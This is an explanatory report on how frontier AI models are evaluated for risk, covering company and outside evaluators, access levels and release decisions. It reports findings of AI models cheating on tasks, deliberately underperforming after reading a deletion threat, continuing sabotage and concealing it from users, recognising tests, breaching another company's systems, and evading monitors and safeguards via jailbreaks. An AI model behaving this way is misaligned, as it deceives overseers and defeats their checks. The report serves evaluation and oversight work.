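# Who evaluates the risks of frontier AI, what they are allowed to see, and how the results decide a release

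## What a risk evaluation is and where outsiders come in

A risk evaluation tests an AI model and examines how its maker handles it, to find out whether the model could contribute to severe harm. This report covers evaluations of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that trains a model, called its developer, also decides whether and when to release it. Developers do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The rest is done by external evaluators, people or bodies outside the developer that test its models or examine its safety claims. Most are nonprofit research groups, government institutes or academics. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who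 runs a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, estimated that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### The harms and the tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped guide, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as those on jobs. Evaluators of frontier models mostly work on a narrower set of risks. One is that someone without specialist training could use a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. Another is that criminals and state hackers could use a model to break into computer systems. A third is loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions with no malicious person behind it.

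These worries rest on different kinds of evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with weapons. Nobody had shown that such help had occurred. For loss of control, the evidence is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) run by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the breach to a wave of similar admissions across the industry.

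A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when the tester pushes it to do its best. For example, the tester might ask the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer network. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tester may have given poor instructions or run out of time. Evaluators call a missed ability a false negative, and much of the argument over access is about how to avoid false negatives.

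A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unasked, such as lying or exceeding its instructions. Knowing what a model can do says little about these tendencies. Like a shop owner checking whether a cashier steals, evaluators need the test to go unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so good behaviour in a test has become weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal, though he also thought it very hard to learn much about settings that nobody had tested.

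A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model withstand attempts to misuse it. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers try to get round the model's refusals with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Despite these protections, users can sometimes still obtain harmful material by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

A developer needs the results of all these tests. A model with dangerous knowledge may be safe to release if its safeguards work, but safeguards that block customers' harmful requests may not stop a model from misbehaving unprompted.

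### The working vocabulary

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. During training, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. An evaluator who tested an early checkpoint has not tested the model that later went on sale. Developers usually also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and a helpful-only model is a version without that training. Evaluators ask for this version because refusals hide what a model can do. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to explain it, and a user who gets around the refusal will then get the explanation.

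Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide it from ordinary users. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that seeing it helps testers distinguish a refusal, or an apparently weak performance, from a real limit of ability, and can reveal dangerous patterns of reasoning.

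Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run research, often before the public can use it. A release usually comes with a system card, the developer's report on its tests, results and protections, although NPR found that these can include few details of how the developer reached its results. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level.

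These documents are based on a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which protections and who decides. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen protections. One such rule is roughly that if tests show a model can meaningfully help novices build and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer must tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

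### Why testing before release is not enough

Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, and many AI safety frameworks borrowed that pattern by scheduling tests just before public launch. The pattern suits products that mainly endanger the buyer. But METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, argued in January 2025 that merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house can endanger the public.

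Theft is the simplest case. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a test before launch comes too late if the weights were stolen months earlier. METR added that a developer can end the risk from malicious customers by withdrawing the product, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts for as long as the weights exist and security is weak. Staff could also misuse a model in secret, for ideological or practical reasons. AI agents working inside the company might pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research, copying their own weights to outside computers or persuading people to help them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model, one whose goals diverge from its developer's, might tamper with the training of its successor.

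METR considered tests before release necessary to stop harms such as cybercrime by customers. It also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. It asked them to secure the weights and to publish their policies for models not yet public. It conceded that transparency sometimes reduces security, since a model that nobody knows about is a less obvious target.

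In early 2025 this argument rested largely on an analogy with laboratories that handle pathogens or nuclear material, which must take precautions long before anything leaves the site. The Hugging Face breach then provided a real example. Apollo Research pointed out that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught it, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in this conclusion, as it was then preparing to place its own staff inside developers, but that does not change the order of events. The breach supports the worry about agents, while the worries about theft and misuse by staff still rest on the analogy.

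Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, including whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs and what staff do when it raises an alarm. Evaluators can't learn this by questioning the model, so they also need information about those procedures.

### From question to decision

An outside evaluation has six steps. Someone chooses a question, the developer admits an evaluator and then grants access, the evaluator gathers evidence, someone writes a report, and someone decides how to respond. The developer holds most of the power in this process.

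The developer largely chooses which questions an evaluation addresses, and does so early, in its safety framework. Of the twelve frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, while unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less emphasis. Outsiders can propose questions, but the developer can narrow them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced outside assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower in scope than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators choose their questions freely only when they test a model already on sale, and then they face the same filters and usage limits as any customer.

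Outside evaluators need an invitation from the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Mother Jones reported that in many of the November arrangements, OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and can choose which OpenAI staff the team may talk to.

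Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators often get black-box access, which lets them put questions to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access opens the internals fully, including the ability to retrain the model. The developer sets the terms here too, and evaluators can get less than was agreed. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but received four. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, at least 20 are often necessary. Developers have reasons to limit access. An outsider with deep access could leak trade secrets or misuse a helpful-only model, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think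 that safeguards used in other industries can probably contain these problems.

Evaluators have the most influence over the evidence because they design the tests and interpret the results, but the earlier steps limit what they can do. Mother Jones reported that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in total at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, and that they had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

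The developer writes the system card and chooses what it contains. Some evaluators publish their own findings, but the developer may have the right to redact them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made. These disclosures are useful, but they don't let readers check the reasoning behind the conclusions.

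The release decision normally stays with the developer, though outsiders may disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It is hard to tell whether outsiders' findings change anything. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings of significant risk, they found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies can fix a fault quietly, or without crediting the person who found it, so the figure reflects only what the public can verify, and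 companies may well have done more.

### The first arrangements, 2023 and 2024

Developers had even more control over evaluations at the start. In early 2023 ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team and the forerunner of METR, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the testers had early access to several versions of the model but could not fine-tune it, that is, train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. They also did not have the final version, which could take in longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need both fine-tuning and the final version to judge the risky capabilities in question reliably.

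By 2024, critics were complaining that developers hardly used outside evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and few other groups could cite any. Google DeepMind was a partial exception because it had let outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks with its safety filters turned down or off.

METR objected to the idea that it had been auditing anyone and described its 2023 work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform a release. These were the best-known outside evaluations of the period, and by METR's own account they had failed at nearly every link of the chain.

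At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and did not require outside evaluation. Companies would consider external evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, "if at all", outside parties took part in assessing risk.

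By late 2026 some evaluators had far more access. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI's November programme was narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

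## The evaluators: company teams, private groups and government institutes

Company staff run most of the tests on a frontier model. Outsiders bring tests that the company did not design, and government testers may also know things about weapons and hacking that a company cannot find out. Even after all of these groups have tested a model, it can be released with some risks that nobody outside the company has checked.

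### Company teams

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, describes two stages of internal testing. An internal team first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the team tests whether the protections reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Forum holds that outside assessments can complement this process but not replace it. This view is unsurprising from an industry body, but some tests do need an insider. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains good examples. It covers three models from July 2026: the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

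Companies have their users' conversations, which outsiders lack. To forecast how Sol would behave after release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, removed the final reply and had Sol write a new one. Software then labelled the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns of conversation. To check the method, OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had actually done. The median error was a factor of 1.2.

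Such conversations are real, so they also look real to the model. OpenAI's monitor found almost no reasoning about tests or graders in these simulations, but far more in some artificial tests, particularly coding tasks that were impossible to complete. An outside group can't run this kind of test unless the developer shares the conversations.

Company staff can also build tests from their own work. OpenAI tested its models on 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. Staff can also fix the problems they find. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 chip-hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best of these attacks. It completed 10.0% with the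 original safeguards on and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. The 0% result covers only that attack, however, and outsiders kept finding others.

The drawback is that the company evaluates its own models. OpenAI chose the biology tests for GPT-5.6 and decided which scores would be worrying. One test asked the models to predict which altered versions of a gene-therapy virus would assemble properly, as a stand-in for the ability to design dangerous biological agents. OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.600, and Sol scored 0.529. The threshold is a judgment rather than a natural boundary, and a company with a product to sell has an interest in where it is set.

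OpenAI did take expert advice on that mark. It was also cautious about the lower of its two danger levels, High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It treated all three models as High, although it thought further laboratory studies might show they were below that level.

### The forms that outside work takes

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work that a developer can invite outsiders to do: independent evaluation, review of the developer's methods, and probing by subject experts.

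In an independent evaluation, a group applies its own tests and reaches its own conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum sees the main benefit as using methods that differ from the developer's, since a safety claim is stronger if it holds up under a test that the developer did not design. Independent evaluations also include attempts to break a model's safeguards.

A methodology review suits tests that outsiders can't run themselves. In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and needed to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into something dangerous. Testing this required retraining the model that way on a large scale, which few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment to do. OpenAI therefore did the retraining itself, and outside assessors spent several weeks examining the method and results. Their recommendations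 changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest.

The Forum concedes that this kind of review can't catch mistakes made while running the tests. Outsiders can catch them through replication, which means running the developer's tests again, and they sometimes find that a small change in wording alters the score. A full rerun is expensive, so assessors more often repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

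When subject experts probe a model, the results depend on their judgement. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only version of the model and asked them to work through biological scenarios of their own. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This is closer to real laboratory work than a written exam, but to estimate what a novice would gain, experts have to imagine lacking their own knowledge.

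Some outside work examines the company as a whole rather than the model or the tests. METR has published methods for assessing whether a developer's training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR ran exercises of this sort from February to March 2026 and again from August to October.

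Commercial firms have also entered AI evaluation. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in mid-September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic.

### Private groups

Private evaluators specialise, and most have worked with more than one developer. This lets them compare competing companies' models on the same tests, sometimes before any of the models are public.

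METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, tests how much models can do on their own, especially in software and AI research. Its public list has 15 reports, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both, and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. Anthropic cites METR's work to support its own judgements. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers at AI research and added that METR's testing was consistent with this.

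METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The measure gave no reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated unusually often by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

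METR did not consider the result a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, drawing on other evaluation results and on incident reports that OpenAI had shared. METR (2026) also lists OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire among the material it received, so part of the evidence is the company's own account. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence. That interpretation is generous, since the model broke the rules of its test. OpenAI also reported that its own experiments had found more of certain kinds of misbehaviour in Sol than in GPT-5.5.

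Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 assessments, twelve of OpenAI models, three of Anthropic models and one of a Meta model, Muse Spark. In the Muse Spark assessment, from May 2026, Apollo found that the model recognised tests more often than any it had studied before. Meta could not have learned this without comparing Muse Spark with other companies' models.

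Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier OpenAI models. In 16% of samples, Sol's output mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. That could mean that Sol recognized tests less often, or only that it wrote this down less often where evaluators could read it. Apollo also checked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, and found that Sol's accuracy did not fall when it was given a reason to answer wrongly.

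A system card can name an outside group that reached no verdict on the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on external testing from Apollo, but Apollo wrote in its own entry for that model that it had declined to provide any formal assessment.

SecureBio tests models on both knowledge of biology and practical work. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" variant, whose name suggests it lacks the usual guardrails. This variant found a way round some systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but had important limitations in judgement and in handling risk.

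SecureBio also wrote the virology questions that OpenAI uses in its own tests. Human virologists averaged 22.1% on them. OpenAI measured Sol at 55.5%, and the strongest setup SecureBio reported on its virology test scored 53.5%. The similar scores are reassuring because they show that OpenAI ran the test competently, but they don't show that the test measures the right thing, since both depend on SecureBio's questions.

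Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can hack. One of its test suites has models look for unknown flaws in software and hardware that people use now. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in this suite, while GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205. Sol found, for example, a flaw in a widely used database system that let users with read-only permission change and delete data. Sol solved none of the nine hardest challenges, and Irregular found that it still struggled with well-defended targets. OpenAI decided that Sol fell short of the top danger level for hacking. Irregular's results support that decision, though OpenAI also relied on its own tests.

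Transluce and Goodfire are two of the four assessors in OpenAI's November programme, but neither appears among the outside testers of GPT-5.6. Transluce is a research nonprofit, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside a model between question and answer. According to NPR, Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Several evaluators, including SecureBio, follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

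### Government institutes

Governments can let their testers see classified information. A government scientist with clearance might be able to compare a model's answer with secret files on weapons programmes, which a company biologist can't do. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessment may be particularly useful in classified areas, where developers may lack the data or the expertise.

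The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, did more kinds of test on GPT-5.6 Sol than any other outsider. It cannot require developers to hand over a model and works by agreement with them. In one hacking test, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access to the network and told it to attack. It warned that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

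AISI also tests whether models sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its use on four models, including Claude Opus 4.1. The model acts as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, and the testers look for signs that it deliberately does safety work badly. They also examine how well it can tell the simulation from real use.

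AISI tested Sol for sabotage and found no confirmed case in which Sol started it. When the testers gave Sol work in which sabotage had already begun, Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases. In 76% of those, it discussed the sabotage in its chain of thought but did not tell the user. OpenAI relayed AISI's advice to read the results cautiously because Sol occasionally showed that it suspected a test.

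Related tests examined whether another program could catch Sol misbehaving. Monitors remained effective when they could read Sol's reasoning, but were much less reliable when they saw only its actions. On machine learning tasks with impossibly high target scores, Sol often wrote in its reasoning that its strategy was cheating, then played this down in its summary for the user. In a separate hacking test that had no solution, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI.

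AISI's safeguard testing is relevant to OpenAI's 0% figure because in every round AISI found universal jailbreaks that defeated the protections against hacking, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

AISI also tests Anthropic's models. It found Claude Opus 5 modestly worse at hacking than Mythos 5, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 5*.

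The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 NIST announced expanded agreements with developers that let CAISI test models before and after public release. Officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan. Under Lutnick, CAISI also became the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often reduced or removed a model's safeguards for these tests.

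In April, OpenAI gave CAISI's hacking tests their own section in the GPT-5.5 system card, next to those of AISI and Irregular. The GPT-5.6 card lists no CAISI test, although the US government did affect that release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it then began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. Neither document shows whether government testing led to that request.

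The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over developers, which AISI and CAISI lack. The EU also has a code of practice for developers. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, developers who sign the code must have independent evaluators assess a model unless it is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

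China has state evaluators too. The developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had worked on general safety issues with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which reports to the industry ministry.

### Everyone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is a favourable example because OpenAI names more of its outside testers than most developers. When the Future of Life Institute compared leading models of 2025, it listed nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5. Google DeepMind and xAI reported using outside testers but did not name them. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

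The table shows the outside testers whose work OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card.

| Outside tester | What it examined | Kind of evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology knowledge, use of biological software, evasion of DNA screening | Capability |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws, attacks in several stages, avoiding detection | Capability |
| UK AISI | Hacking, sabotage of safety research, how easily monitors catch misbehaviour, jailbreaks | Capability, propensity and safeguard |
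| METR | Long software tasks, automation of AI research | Capability |
| Apollo Research | Deception, scheming, sabotage, sandbagging | Mainly propensity |
| Four unnamed red-teaming organisations | Universal jailbreaks for hacking and biology | Safeguard |

The four red-teaming organisations worked for more than a month from 3 June and could read the reasoning of the program that checks Sol's answers. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. It does not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check their record or their other business with the company. OpenAI also consulted independent experts on its scenarios for new biological threats, which counts as advice rather than testing.

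Chemical weapons are the clearest gap in the testing. OpenAI rates biological and chemical danger together, but all seven of the capability tests it ran for that rating concern biology, which it prioritized because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. SecureBio also tested only biology, so the chemical part of the rating rests on evidence about biology. Outside testing of chemical capabilities appears to have shrunk since GPT-5 in 2025, when both CAISI and AISI examined them, though either may have done so again without OpenAI reporting it. Nuclear and radiological weapons are not among the categories that OpenAI's safety framework tracks, and no outside tester in the card covered them.

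OpenAI alone also tested for most of the harms an ordinary user might encounter, including bad medical answers, false statements, bias, sexual content involving minors and harmful replies to people in mental distress. OpenAI labels outside evaluations in the card's section headings, and the contents list shows no such label for these sections.

Outsiders did not report capability results for Terra and Luna either. OpenAI rated both as High for biology and hacking, the first time it had given that rating to smaller models in a family. It then reasoned that if Sol fell short of the top danger level for hacking, the weaker models must too. This reasoning is sensible where Sol is the strongest model, as it was on OpenAI's hacking tests. But on one biology test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Terra scored highest of the three once OpenAI counted refusals as correct.

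The card also describes the access controls, monitoring and internal security teams that OpenAI uses to protect the weights from theft. It does not mention anyone outside the company testing these protections.

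## Access to the model itself: outputs, internals and time

Two groups can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because the developer let them see different versions of it. The public product may only refuse a tester's requests, but a tester who can retrain the model can find out whether it still has the knowledge to answer them. Deeper access mainly helps evaluators catch dangers they would otherwise miss. It can also keep them from crediting a model with an ability it lacks, although some of the deeper methods cause such false alarms themselves.

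### From the public product to the chain of thought

Outsiders who test a model already on sale face the same filters and usage limits as customers, so they learn what customers can get out of it but less about the underlying model. Charnock and colleagues add that usage limits can stop an evaluator from repeating a test often enough for a statistically meaningful result. The public is also already exposed to any danger these tests reveal.

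A private interface before release lets evaluators test a model while the developer can still act on the results. They can still only ask questions and read answers, but they often get higher usage limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind gave testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro a larger quota than it gave its business customers, though it was still capped. If the developer offers several checkpoints, evaluators can also see roughly when in training an ability or unwanted behavior appeared.

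The next step is to switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that many products use to block harmful questions and answers. With them on, an evaluator who gets no answer can't tell whether the model didn't know or a classifier blocked it. Evaluators can also run the same test both ways to measure how much protection the classifiers give, as OpenAI did in its own hacking test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

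A helpful-only version lacks the refusals that the ordinary model learned in training. This matters most for capability tests, but Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) also recommends using a helpful-only version for propensity tests, because safety training may suppress a tendency to deceive without removing it. While the safeguards hold, a helpful-only model's score overstates what the public can obtain, so evaluators also need results from the ordinary version.

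Reading the chain of thought helps with both kinds of error. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers in its chain of thought, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. The submitted answers alone would have suggested that it was bad at chemistry.

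Evaluators can also overestimate a model's ability when it succeeds by cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and found many such cases. This review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes if cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success.

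Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if training has not taught the model to leave out thoughts that would reveal misbehavior. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct pressure on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed this was true and did not verify it.

### From log-probabilities to fine-tuning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. Ordinary users see only the chosen token. Evaluators with access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of those numbers, can also see how likely the model was to write something else.

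Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without having to sample it. A small sample can also make a rare behaviour look common, and log-probabilities reduce that error too. But the calculation covers only the exact wording the evaluator tries, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than long answers.

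Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while producing its output. Evaluators can train a probe, a small program that recognises patterns in activations, such as a pattern that tends to accompany lying. They can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a pattern while it runs and watching what changes. These methods might catch a danger that appears in neither the answer nor the written reasoning. But a probe may raise false alarms if it has learned to recognise something that merely accompanied the lies in its training examples.

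Gradients measure how much an output would change if some number in the input or inside the model changed slightly. An evaluator can use them to work out which part of a question most affected the model's response. A program can also use them to search for jailbreaks, repeatedly adjusting a prompt to make a refusal less likely. Without gradients, the search relies much more on trial and error and is more likely to miss a weakness.

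Fine-tuning lets the evaluator change the model by training it further. A model may not show an ability, because of safety training or for some other reason, until it is trained on a few examples of the task done properly. That makes fine-tuning a powerful check against missed abilities, but it can overstate what the original model could do if the extra training teaches it something new. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. They call access white-box only if the evaluator can also rewrite the loss function, the formula that defines what training rewards.

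### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues consider information and time as well as model access. The information covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, its internal test results and its safeguards. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have to rely on ready-made tests and can't repeat the ones that fail. They take their minimum of 20 business days from the EU's code of practice, which asks developers for "appropriate" access.

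They propose three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Proposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Pre-release interface, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
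| AL2 | Log-probabilities, choice of how the software picks tokens, classifier responses, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | More on deployment settings and the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to classifiers | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access safe |

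A developer can give evaluators different levels of access in different areas, and more access in one can partly make up for less in another. For example, evaluators with little time can do more if they see log-probabilities, because they then need fewer samples. But documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them. Some gaps can't be filled this way. For instance, a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, while access to the internals might.

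Many evaluators have received less access than AL1 requires. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison from late 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai all reported that the deepest technical access they had given any outside tester was a helpful-only or base version. Google DeepMind reported switching off its filters and nothing deeper. These are mostly the companies' own survey answers. Some evaluators had received deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had shown classifier scores to the UK and US government institutes.

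Charnock and colleagues think developers can already provide AL2. They describe AL3 as experimental, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

### Experiments on deeper access

Good evidence supports the case for fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unlearn hazardous biology. Saving versions at several stages gave them 64 models, and they added one that another group had published. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks, five that changed only the input and six that tampered with the models' weights or activations.

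The original model answered 70% of a set of biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised that to 28%, so an evaluator who could only ask questions would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. It also matched or beat a confidential input attack from AISI on 60. The fine-tuning used little data and compute, with at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. The comparison also favored the input attacks, because two of them used gradients to find their wording, which a tester limited to outputs can't do.

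The result applies most directly to models whose weights outsiders can download or steal. For a closed model, fine-tuning shows what capabilities might be hidden, though customers may never find a way to reach them. Che and colleagues present this as an advantage, much as engineers test a building with heavier loads than it will carry. Tampering also slightly improved their predictions of how well the most effective input attack would do, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The study tested only models derived from one small parent model.

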